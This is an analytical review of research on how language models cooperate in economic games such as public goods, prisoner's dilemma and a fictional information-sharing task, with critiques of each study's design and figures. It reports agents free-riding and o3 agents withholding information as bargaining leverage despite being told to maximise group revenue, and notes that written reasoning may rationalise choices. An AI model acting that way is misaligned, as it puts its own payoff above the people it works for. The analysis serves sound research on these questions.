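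The headline comparison, between GPT-4o and o1, is not the best one. OpenAI released the two models in May and December 2024, and Li and Shirado assume that models released so close together share their basic training data and architecture, which leaves reasoning as the main difference. That may be right, but o1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which could have changed its behavior in other ways.

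Comparing the models within the Claude and Qwen pairs doesn't depend on this assumption, because each pair is one model with its reasoning switched off and on. In the public goods game, reasoning lowered Claude's cooperation rate by 6 percentage points and Qwen's by 64. In the prisoner's dilemma, both models always cooperated without reasoning. With reasoning, Claude still cooperated in 96 of 100 trials and Qwen in none.

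The two models probably behaved differently because they were reasoning towards different goals, which fits the third expectation. If models defect because reasoning reveals that defection earns more points, Claude should have defected too, since it could almost certainly do the two-line calculation. The differences between developers are also large compared with the effect of reasoning. For example, DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning contributed far less often than Claude with it.

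The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 both gave away points in the dictator game, though a player who cared only about their own points would give nothing. On average, o1 gave 42 points, and it gave nothing in only 16% of trials. DeepSeek-R1 gave 28 points, even though it never cooperated in the other two games. Perhaps the models sometimes defected in those games to avoid being exploited by others who keep their points. That can't happen in the dictator game, because the partner can't do anything.

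The design is also flawed because Option A was the one that helped others or punished an offender in all four games with two options. A model that tended to pick the first option would look both generous and strict, and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in at least 96% of trials in each of these games. Li and Shirado say that future work should randomise the order. A habit of picking the first option can't explain all the results, because the dictator game asks for a number and all five reasoning versions gave less there. GPT-4o also chose Option B in 87 of 100 trials of second-party punishment.

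### Who pays to punish

The results for punishment are much less uniform:

| Pair | Ultimatum game: lowest acceptable offer | Second-party: punished | Third-party: punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 10 → 7 | 13% → 4% | 98% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 9 → 8 | 100% → 74% | 100% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 10 → 22 | 90% → 79% | 95% → 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off → on | 20 → 22 | 92% → 74% | 97% → 100% |
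| Qwen3-30B, reasoning off → on | 28 → 21 | 96% → 57% | 100% → 59% |

Second-party punishment fell with reasoning in all five pairs. But in the other two games, DeepSeek and Claude punished slightly more or demanded better offers with reasoning than without. The paper's abstract states that reasoning models consistently reduce the enforcement of norms, but Li and Shirado acknowledge these exceptions in the body of the paper and suggest that the effect may depend on how each developer implemented reasoning.

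DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, but in all 100 trials it spent 6 points to punish someone who had taken from a third player, with no obvious gain to itself. "Calculated greed" therefore does not fit R1, though it fairly describes o1, which gave less and punished less than GPT-4o.

The models also had to choose between punishing and doing nothing. People can often encourage cooperation by rewarding it instead, and the models behaved differently when Piedrahita and colleagues let them give rewards.

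### How free-riding spreads in mixed groups

An agent that defects in one round might still earn more over a long game, so Li and Shirado also had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds, with no punishment. They ran every mix of GPT-4o and o1 100 times, including groups with only one of the models. They did not tell the models in advance that the game would repeat. After each round, they showed the models everyone's choices and told them that the same group would play again. They withheld the number of rounds to prevent defection near the end and because the models' training data may have included material about repeated public goods games.

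Throughout the game, groups of four GPT-4o agents contributed almost all the time, while groups of four o1 agents contributed about 20% of the time. After ten rounds, the GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points and the o1 groups 740. Li and Shirado call these total payoffs, but the figures match how much more each group earned than it would have by keeping all its points. That gain can be at most 400 points per round, or 4,000 over the game, so the GPT-4o groups got about 98% of it and the o1 groups less than a fifth.

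In the mixed groups, each additional o1 agent lowered the group's earnings, both because o1 contributed less and because the GPT-4o agents started to withhold their contributions too. The GPT-4o agents did so faster when more of their partners were o1. The o1 agents contributed somewhat more when grouped with GPT-4o, but not enough to make up for the loss. Groups with two agents of each model started with a cooperation rate of 57.5% and ended below 50%.

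At first, o1 agents gained from free-riding. But their advantage shrank as the GPT-4o agents stopped contributing, and o1 agents in mixed groups ended up with less than members of an all-GPT-4o group.

GPT-4o's retreat from contributing is roughly the recommended strategy in the theory of repeated games, so it reflects more than a cooperative model picking up selfishness from others. An agent that kept contributing whatever the others did would be easy to exploit, and Li and Shirado say that unconditional generosity is not always the best strategy. However, the retreat also hurts the loyal contributors.

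In the fishery, by contrast, strong models could sometimes persuade a weaker one to fish less. The players in Li and Shirado's groups could communicate only through their contributions, and they couldn't tell from a contribution of zero whether another player was greedy, afraid or retaliating. No one has shown that letting players talk would have restored cooperation in the mixed groups, but it is an obvious experiment to try.

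### Choosing a group that can punish

Piedrahita and colleagues gave the agents a better way to respond to free-riders. They adapted a 2006 experiment with people by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, and had seven copies of the same model play 15 rounds. In each round:

1. Every agent chooses between two groups. In one, members can punish and reward each other. In the other, they can't.
2. Every agent gets 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its own group's pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and the group's members share it equally.
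3. Every agent has another 20 tokens for the last stage. Members of the group with sanctions can spend theirs on other members. A reward token costs 1 and gives the recipient 1, while a punishment token costs 1 and takes 3 from the recipient. Agents keep whatever they don't spend.

Each agent ends the round with 52 tokens if all seven join the same group and contribute everything, and with 40 if nobody contributes.

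In a group of seven, an agent that contributes all 20 of its tokens gets 4.6 back through its share of the pool, and so loses 15.4. If each of the other six members spends one token on punishing a free-rider, the free-rider loses 18, so even a selfish agent does better by contributing. Rewards could also make contributing the better choice, but the six would have to spend at least 16 tokens in total on each contributor, instead of 6 on each free-rider.

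The agents could not talk to each other. They saw their own choices and reasons from the last five rounds, and the anonymized choices and payoffs of all the others. The simulation shuffled the agents' ID numbers every round, so no agent could retaliate against a particular free-rider in later rounds or build a reputation.

In the original experiment, people gradually moved to the group with sanctions. By the final rounds, 93% had joined it, and contributions averaged 18.3 of 20 tokens across the experiment.

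### Four patterns over 15 rounds

Piedrahita and colleagues tested four non-reasoning models and three reasoning models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. They sorted the results into four patterns:

- Contributions rose or stayed high, and agents mostly settled in the group with sanctions. All four non-reasoning models followed this pattern, although GPT-4o-mini joined that group much less often than the other three.
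- Contributions declined towards zero, and agents left the group with sanctions. Only o1-mini did this.
- Contributions stayed at a fixed middling level, such as 10 tokens, whatever happened. This was o3-mini at low and medium effort.
- Contributions swung between high and low. This was o1-preview, an early version of o1, and o3-mini at high effort.

The table below gives the averages over all rounds. A free-rider here is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

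| Model | Contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Free-riding | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
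| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

All four non-reasoning models contributed more than any reasoning model. The paper's title describes reasoning models as becoming free-riders, which fits o1-mini well and o1-preview partly, but not o3-mini at medium effort, which never free-rode and always chose the group with sanctions. The evidence for the "unstable" pattern is also thin, because Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run each of o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, compared with five runs for each of the others.

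The payoffs are less tidy than the contributions, and the reason is punishment. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, so it leaves the group's total unchanged. A punishment token destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. If c is the average contribution and p is the average number of punishment tokens that each agent hands out per round, the average payoff is

$$40 + 0.6c - 4p.$$

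GPT-4o's agents almost never punished, and they earned 48.1 tokens per round, close to the 48.2 that the formula gives with p = 0. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 5 tokens more than GPT-4o but earned less. GPT-4o-mini would have earned 48.9 without punishment but earned 41.4, less than o1-preview and o3-mini at low effort, which both contributed much less. o3-mini at high effort earned 37.0, less than its agents would have had if nobody had ever contributed or punished. Agents that are willing to contribute may still be unable to keep their losses from punishment low, so the paper's claim that the non-reasoning models consistently earned more is too strong.

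Every model used rewards more than punishments. The people in the 2006 experiment punished 1.66 times for each time they rewarded, while the ratios for the models ranged from 0.00 for GPT-4o to 0.88 for o3-mini at high effort. Piedrahita and colleagues wonder whether the models understand deterrence or simply prefer pleasant interactions. In Li and Shirado's games, however, GPT-4o punished a third party in 98% of trials when its only alternative was to do nothing. GPT-4o seems willing to punish an offender when it has no other way to respond, but it seems to prefer rewarding good behaviour when it can.

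### The reasons the agents gave

Piedrahita and colleagues prompted every agent to justify each decision and used GPT-4o to sort the justifications into 15 types. For decisions about how much to contribute, 91.5% of the four cooperative models' justifications referred to encouraging cooperation, compared with 28.1% of o1-mini's. About 28% of o1-mini's justifications referred to free-riding and 36% to a Nash equilibrium or similar ideas. For the cooperative models, the figures were 0.1% and 3.6%.

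The cooperative models also mentioned maximising payoffs in 84.5% of their contribution decisions, so the difference between the two sets of models is not simply that one reasons about the group and the other about itself. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, contributed all 20 tokens to maximise the project's earnings and, by extension, its own payoff. This reasoning is wrong for a single round, because each token returns only 0.23 to the agent that contributes it. Llama also wrote that a large contribution might influence how others hand out rewards and punishments, which is a better argument. Some of Llama's cooperation may therefore be the kind of mistake that the second expectation attributes to weaker agents, and that better reasoning would correct.

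Other results suggest that neither model was calculating very carefully. When Piedrahita and colleagues varied the factor by which the pool grows, Llama contributed about 94% of its tokens at 1.2, 1.6 and 2.5. At 2.5, a contribution costs the contributor less and helps the group more, but o1-mini's contributions fell from 27% of its tokens to 7%. Nothing in the logic of free-riding explains why an agent should give less when giving becomes cheaper. (Each variation had only one run, so this could be chance.)

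### From reasoning to capability

Suppose we accept that o1 and o1-mini cooperated less than GPT-4o. How much does that tell us about capability?

The two studies conflict on whether writing out reasoning makes a model defect, although their results appear to support each other. In Li and Shirado's first experiment, GPT-4o mostly defected once it had to write out a few steps before choosing. In Piedrahita and colleagues' game, it never free-rode, even though the required answer format also made it write out its reasoning before every choice. DeepSeek-V3 contributed in only 23% of Li and Shirado's trials, yet it never free-rode in the game with sanctions, and it had kept the fishery going for all 12 months. Writing out steps therefore can't be sufficient to make a model defect. The game also matters, because partial contributions, many rounds and sanctions give a model more reasons to cooperate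 and more chances to find them.

Only one comparison in Piedrahita and colleagues' study changes the amount of reasoning and nothing else, and it doesn't show reasoning reducing contributions. Across three levels of reasoning effort, o3-mini's average contributions rose with effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. I wouldn't rely heavily on this result, because the last figure comes from a single run in which contributions swung widely and free-riding was common.

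Another concern is that the models treated the game as a textbook problem. Public goods games are common in economics textbooks, so a model trained to solve problems may give the textbook answer. Piedrahita and colleagues named the game in their prompts, one of which included the instruction to "reason deeply about the best strategy". They also included each agent's rank in the history it saw, which could encourage it to try to beat the others.

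To test whether the wording was responsible, Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote the game as a story about neighbours investing in a community project. They concluded that it was not, because Llama's behaviour did not change and o1-mini still contributed much less than Llama. But o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% to 46%, a sizeable change, though again from one run. Agents also read in the story that their success depended on how well the group collaborated, so the new version may have encouraged cooperation as well as disguising the game. A fairer test would hide the textbook vocabulary without adding any encouragement.

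Another objection is that o1 made no mistake, because keeping the points is the dominant choice in a one-round public goods game. On this view, recognizing that shows a better understanding of the game than missing it. Li and Shirado reply that their prompts did not rule out future rounds, so the models had to decide as if the game might continue. This only partly answers the objection. If other players would stop contributing after a defection, cooperating earns more points on average when the chance of another round is above one third. But the prompt did not state that chance or indicate that the others would respond that way.

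The ten-round game is better evidence. The o1 agents learned after each round that the game was continuing, but they missed more than four-fifths of the possible gain. Permanent defection is an equilibrium of the repeated game, so each agent's choices are individually defensible. Even so, a group of skilled strategic reasoners with a common interest in cooperating should be able to do better. Li and Shirado use "social intelligence" to mean this ability to get good outcomes through interaction with others.

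Li and Shirado have offered two explanations for why training models to reason might reduce cooperation. They first suggested that reasoning techniques descend from programs built to beat people at games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. In the final version of their paper, they emphasise instead that models train and compete on benchmarks that resemble contests. They tested neither explanation. The second is more plausible, although a mathematics problem, unlike a contest, has no opponent. Li and Shirado also note that models do cooperate when prompts spell out prosocial norms, so failing to cooperate is not a fixed limit of reasoning models.

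Their large samples should not give too much confidence either, because a hundred trials of one prompt measure how consistently a model answers that prompt, not how it would answer a differently worded one. PsyPost's *Smarter AI models show more selfish behavior* quotes Shirado as saying that greater intelligence "does not mean that model can actually develop a better society". The evidence supports this more modest claim much better than it supports the article's headline.

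Finally, GPT-4o and the o1 series date from 2024, and developers have replaced them several times since. The nearest check on newer models is Tewolde and colleagues' 2026 comparison, in which all six models defected in every one-round dilemma, with or without reasoning. It used different games and prompts, so it isn't a replication. But if it is representative, the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models has closed in one-round games because non-reasoning models now defect too. That would fit the idea that the habit of defecting comes from training and doesn't require long reasoning when the model chooses.

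*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a harder game, where a group must contribute for some time before the project returns anything. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B, which the study treats as the stronger reasoner, drifted into free-riding and never reached the profitable stage, while groups of Llama3-8B did. However, both are small models from before 2025 and come from different developers, so this comparison has the same problem as the one between GPT-4o and o1, but worse.

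## Helping that costs nothing: the information-sharing experiment

In the games described so far, an agent could often earn more by defecting, so a defection may have shown only that it understood the payoffs. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed that incentive. Its agents could help each other at no cost to themselves, and the prompt told them to maximise the whole group's revenue. Groups of OpenAI's o3 still completed only 17% as many tasks as agents following a simple cooperative rule, compared with 50% for groups of the smaller o3-mini and 79% for groups of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

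The experiment is also meant to separate two possible reasons for a low score. An agent may be able to help but not do so (a cooperation failure), or it may be unable to carry out the task (a competence failure). The method works well for some of the eight models and poorly for others, including o3-mini.

### What it costs to send a piece of information

Ten copies of one model act as employees of a fictional company for 20 rounds. Each agent starts with its own share of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. Every agent always has two open tasks. Each task lists four pieces chosen at random, and the agent can submit the task only when it holds all four. Submitting a task earns the agent $10,000, and a new task replaces it.

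The agents take turns in a random order each round. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces, post public messages and submit tasks, with no limit on the number of actions. A public directory shows which pieces each agent holds, and a revenue board shows how much each agent has earned.

Suppose agent A holds three of the pieces it needs, and agent B holds the fourth. If B sends it, A completes the task and the group earns $10,000. B's revenue does not change, because it counts only the tasks that B submits:

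$$R_B = \$10{,}000 \times (\text{tasks that B submits}).$$

B keeps a copy of whatever it sends, so sending doesn't hurt its own tasks, and sending doesn't use up its turn. If B sends a false number, A's task earns half as much, but B loses nothing.

This is therefore not a social dilemma. A selfish agent has no direct reason to send or to withhold, while an agent that follows its instructions should always send. B could still withhold a piece to get something in return later. But bargaining gains nothing if the other agents send whatever anyone requests, as their instructions imply they should. (Whether models help when it does cost them something is a separate question, for a later section.)

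### Where the ceiling of 204 tasks comes from

For comparison, Yadav and colleagues programmed agents to request every missing piece, send every piece requested of them, and submit every task as soon as it is ready. Each agent requests the pieces for its two tasks in one round, then submits both tasks and receives new ones in the next. Over ten of these two-round cycles, ten agents complete 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. The measured average was 204, because copies of the pieces spread over time, so an agent sometimes already holds everything a new task requires.

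The rules allow a higher score than this figure, which Yadav and colleagues call the perfect-play ceiling. Every agent could send all its pieces to everyone in the first round, without waiting for requests, and then submit two tasks in each of the remaining 19 rounds. The group would then submit about 380 tasks in total. The percentages below therefore compare each group with the request-and-send routine, not with the best possible score. This doesn't affect the ranking of the models, but even the best group completed well under half of what was possible.

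### Results for eight models

Yadav and colleagues ran each model five times. The response rate is the number of truthful transfers as a percentage of requests. It can exceed 100% because transfers of pieces that nobody requested also count.

| Model | Tasks completed | Share of ceiling | Response rate | Ready tasks submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 78.9% | 108.1% | 99.8% |
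| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 64.7% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 50.4% | 94.6% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 45.8% | 52.0% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 30.5% | 65.9% | 67.9% |
| o3 | 34.4 | 16.9% | 60.1% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 5.8% | 77.0% | 11.0% |

The models fell short in different ways. GPT-5-mini's agents answered fewer than half of the requests they received but submitted nearly every task that was ready. GPT-4.1-mini's agents answered most requests but submitted hardly any tasks. The o3 agents did poorly on both measures. They left more than half of their ready tasks unsubmitted. This lowered their own revenue as well as the group's, so selfishness alone can't explain their behaviour.

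Yadav and colleagues measured capability using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The correlation between a model's score and its share of the ceiling was 0.16, with a p-value of 0.71. They conclude that capability does not predict cooperation.

Eight models are too few to show how capability relates to cooperation. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. The number of tasks completed also reflects competence, not just willingness to help. Comparisons within companies are inconclusive too, since o3 did worse than o3-mini but Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

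*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, also used Chatbot Arena scores (under the site's newer name, LMArena), but tested more than 30 models rather than eight, in over 5,000 negotiation games. More capable agents increased the total gains from a deal and also took more from weaker partners. This doesn't contradict the result for free help, because negotiators have interests of their own to defend.

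### Separating willingness from skill

An agent in this experiment has to request pieces, send pieces and submit tasks. A group's total doesn't reveal which of these went wrong, so Yadav and colleagues automated part of the work in two further tests:

- With automatic requests, the system asks the listed holders for every missing piece in every round. The agents decide whether to send anything. If they complete few tasks even though everyone has asked for the right pieces, Yadav and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a lack of cooperation.
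- With automatic fulfilment, the system truthfully answers every request an agent makes. The agents decide what to request and when to submit. Since nobody can withhold anything, a shortfall here indicates a lack of competence.

The table gives the tasks completed in each test as a share of the ceiling.

| Model | Automatic requests | Automatic fulfilment | No automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.1% | 89.2% | 78.9% |
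| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.7% | 80.3% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.4% | 25.6% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.5% | 75.5% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.1% | 14.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.6% | 95.3% | 38.6% |
| o3-mini | 17.2% | 92.1% | 50.4% |
| o3 | 15.2% | 94.9% | 16.9% |

Comparing o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash shows why the method is useful. Both did badly without automation. When the system made the requests, Flash rose to 86% while o3 stayed at 15%. When the system answered the requests, o3 rose to 95% and Flash fell slightly, to 26%. So Flash's agents mostly sent what others asked for but were poor at getting what they needed. The o3 agents requested pieces and submitted tasks almost perfectly, but only when the system sent the pieces for them.

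The results also differ by developer. With automatic requests, the four OpenAI models have the four lowest scores, at 15% to 30%, while the models from Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek range from 70% to 99%. This fits the third expectation, that disposition matters more than capability, if the OpenAI models share some habit from their training. Another possible explanation is that they all have difficulty with this prompt or answer format. Reasoning doesn't explain the difference, because DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model. It had a response rate of 96% with automatic requests, even though it never cooperated in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma or public goods game.

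### The problem with o3-mini

Without automation, o3-mini had a response rate of 94.6% and completed half of the maximum number of tasks. With automatic requests, it completed 17% of the maximum. Automating part of an agent's work should not cut its output by two-thirds if the agent is willing to help. Yadav and colleagues nevertheless classify o3-mini as limited by cooperation, and they don't discuss the mismatch.

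A possible explanation from the fuller results is that some models submitted a smaller share of their ready tasks. With automatic requests, o3-mini's response rate was still 76.5%, but it submitted only 60.7% of its ready tasks, down from 95.4%. The pattern is clearer for GPT-5-mini. Its response rate rose from 45% to 65%, but it completed half as many tasks, and the share of ready tasks it submitted fell from 95% to 71%.

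The test doesn't isolate the agents' willingness to send information, because they still have to submit their own tasks. The constant requests may have distracted them from submitting. A cleaner test would automate submission as well, so that the agents only decide whether to send information.

Part of o3-mini's drop may also come from needing four pieces of information at once. If each piece arrives 76.5% of the time, all four arrive about 34% of the time. Multiplying that by the share of ready tasks that o3-mini submitted gives 21%, close to the actual 17%. But the same calculation predicts 4% for GPT-5-mini without automation, whereas the actual figure was 39%, presumably because agents could ask again or ask another agent.

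The response rates are uncertain because Yadav and colleagues report different ones in their main results and in a comparison of shorter and longer games. For the standard 20-round game, the comparison lists a rate of 70.5% for o3-mini, although the number of tasks is the same as in the main results. GPT-4.1-mini's rate is 15.8% in the comparison and 77.0% in the main results. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the task totals are safer evidence.

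There is a similar problem in the paper's test with 20 agents. The paper reports that the share of ready tasks o3-mini submitted collapsed from 95% to 47%. But the second figure is the 187 tasks it completed divided by 400, the nominal ceiling for 20 agents. Measured against the ceiling in both cases, o3-mini fell only from 50% to 47%. DeepSeek-R1 did get much worse, since 20 agents completed no more tasks than ten.

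*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) uses a different method to separate the difficulty of a task from the difficulty of working together. It compares one agent that has all the information with two agents that each see only part of it, and attributes the drop in success to coordination. This avoids the submission problem, but the drop alone doesn't show whether the agents were unwilling to share or bad at it.

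### Withholding in the agents' written thoughts

The prompt required agents to explain their strategy each turn in a "private thoughts" field. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these entries for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting one's own tasks first. These phrases appeared in 39.3% of o3's entries, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. The o3 agents also wrote about trade and bargaining, although the rules contain no market. They often planned to request pieces first and share only if conditions were met, whereas agents running on the most successful models tended to answer requests first.

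This is good evidence that o3's agents treated the task as a negotiation. Only 0.1% of o3-mini's entries contained such phrases, which suggests that its agents did not. That makes it harder to believe that o3-mini's drop with automatic requests was deliberate. The runs used for this analysis also seem to differ from the main ones, since o3-mini averaged 27 tasks in them instead of 103.

An agent's written thoughts may not show why it acted as it did, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that models may be rationalising their choices. The examples in the prompt put the list of actions before the private thoughts, so an agent may have been explaining actions it had already written down. Searching for phrases is also crude, because a search for "withhold" would match even a statement that the agent had no reason to withhold anything.

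The o3 agents may also have misunderstood the rules. One planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". That would make sense if sending a piece meant losing it, and the published prompt doesn't include the fact that senders keep a copy. An agent could find this out, because the pieces it had sent stayed in its own list. Another agent called a piece with the value 100 "a great bargaining chip", as if the number were a price. Telling the agents that they keep a copy would be an easy way to test this explanation. If o3 then shared freely, it would have failed to share earlier because it misunderstood the rules, not because it was unwilling to cooperate.

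### An explicit protocol, a bonus and a hidden ranking

Yadav and colleagues tried three ways to improve the results. The first was an explicit protocol that told agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit tasks as soon as they could. The second was a bonus of $1,000 for every piece an agent sent. The third hid the revenue board, public system messages, and the agent's record of its own earlier thoughts. The table shows the average number of tasks completed.

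| Model | Original | Protocol | Bonus | Hidden board and records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 | 162.8 | 161.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 | 125.8 | 112.2 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 | 123.0 | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 166.4 | 137.3 | 118.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 | 137.3 | 117.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 64.4 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 100.0 | 42.0 |
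| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 | 14.2 | 25.2 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols help models that lack competence and bonuses help models that cooperate too little. The claim about bonuses fits o3, which completed almost three times as many tasks with the bonus. The other results fit less well. GPT-5-mini scored 95% on competence, yet it gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a clear competence problem, but the protocol helped it only a little. One reason may be that the protocol also tells agents to send what others request, so it addresses both kinds of failure.

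The bonus was also larger than it first appears, because senders earned 10% of a task's value per piece and a task needs four pieces. Together they could earn up to 40% of the task's value. The bonus increased both how often agents sent pieces and how often they submitted finished tasks. The o3 agents' response rate rose from 60% to 69%, while the share of ready tasks they submitted rose from 45% to 77%, even though the bonus didn't reward submission.

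*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) suggests that better reasoning moves models towards whatever a game's stated incentives reward, whether that is cooperation or defection. The jump in o3's results with the bonus fits this idea. o3's behaviour without the bonus fits only if "incentives" means the agent's own payoff, because the stated goal of maximising group revenue already favoured sending information.

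The revenue board was hidden to stop agents from comparing themselves with each other, because such comparisons can make people less helpful too. An agent that wants to come first has a reason to withhold information, since every piece it sends helps a rival. Task completions rose by 29% for o3-mini and 49% for GPT-5-mini, but fell by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4, with a wide margin of error. The experiment can't show that removing the ranking caused these changes, because agents also lost their earlier thoughts, including any bargaining plans they had written there. Hiding only the board would be a better test.

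### Newer models

All eight models date from 2025. The closest evidence on newer models comes from *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), which tested nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a different setting. Agents whose work depended on each other could save intermediate results in a shared store, which the prompt described as a convenience for their own use. Gemini 3.7 Flash never saved one in 100 trials, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 9 of 50. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano saved them in every trial.

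A model's rank in its developer's range, from small and cheap to most advanced, did not predict whether it saved its results. The result for free help was similar, but nobody asked the agents in this experiment to share, so an agent that saved nothing was not refusing a request. The wording of the instructions made a large difference for GPT-6 Astra. When the researchers removed a general instruction about how to work, three-quarters of its agents never saved their own result after finding the store empty.

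## Prisoner's dilemmas across many models, partners and memory lengths

The information-sharing experiment compared only eight models, too few to show what predicts cooperation. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play the same 38 games. The models performed similarly in coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso concludes that a model's developer matters more than its size, its generation or whether it reasons.

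The cooperation rate also depends on the partner and on how many past rounds a model can see. This helps explain why models cooperate most of the time in some studies and always defect in others.

### Twenty-five models and 38 games

Ten of the games measure cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. The other 28 cover coordination, competition, fairness, trust, negotiation, risk and strategic depth (how many steps ahead a player reasons about others).

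Each prompt gave the rules and payoffs in words, listed the outcome of every earlier round, and asked for a choice. The options were labelled with neutral letters, such as J and F, and appeared in random order, so a habit of picking the first option can't explain the results. Li and Shirado's design could not rule out such a habit. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated this number. The published example prompt does not tell the model what to aim for.

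Affonso measured how much the models differed using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). It was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. For cooperation, it is about 0.5 when calculated the same way from the published rates. The four larger Claude models cooperated in 69.0% to 71.5% of decisions, while GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 6.3% and 1.5%.

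| Model | Cooperation rate | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
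| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Affonso describes the spread as 48-fold. That ratio is sensitive to small changes because the lowest rate is so close to zero. It would halve if GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 3% of decisions instead of 1.5%. The gap of 70 percentage points is more stable. The rates also pool all ten cooperation games, although the paper's opening figure labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates. One of the ten is the El Farol bar game, where going to a bar is worthwhile only if fewer than 60% of players go, so it isn't obvious which choice is the cooperative one.

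### The partner's share of a cooperation rate

A model's cooperation rate depends on its partners as well as on the model itself. Claude Opus 4.6, which cooperated 71.5% of the time, always cooperated in the first round, then nearly always after its partner had cooperated and almost never after its partner had defected. If it kept to the rates in the table, it would cooperate in about 94% of rounds in a ten-round game with a partner that always cooperates, and in about 14% with one that always defects.

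Larger and smaller models faced different sets of partners. Affonso tested nine larger models, including the four Claude models at the top, only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, once per combination of game and strategy. The 16 smaller models faced those strategies too, but also played each other and copies of themselves, with five trials per combination. As a result, the partner had cooperated in the previous round in 72% of Opus 4.6's rounds after the first, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 31% for GPT-5 Nano.

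This hardly matters for GPT-5 Nano, which defected whatever its partner had done. For Haiku it matters a lot. If Haiku had seen as many cooperative moves as Opus did, its own rate after the first round would have been about 51% instead of 37%, compared with 68% for Opus. That would close nearly half the gap between the two Claude models. (The adjustment is rough, because a partner's moves depend partly on how the model has treated it.)

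### When the last round is known

The prompt announced that each game would last ten rounds, so the results also show whether models cooperate for the sake of future rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and in none of the tenth, while GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47% to 1.5%. The models took the first step of backward induction by defecting in the last round, but they did not go on to the second, which is to defect in round nine because the other player will defect in round ten anyway.

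Defecting only in the last round can be good play. Against a tit-for-tat partner in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 32 points, while cooperating throughout earns 30 and defecting throughout earns 14. GPT-5 Nano's constant defection was therefore not a sign of strategic skill, because against such a partner it gave up more than half of what it could have earned.

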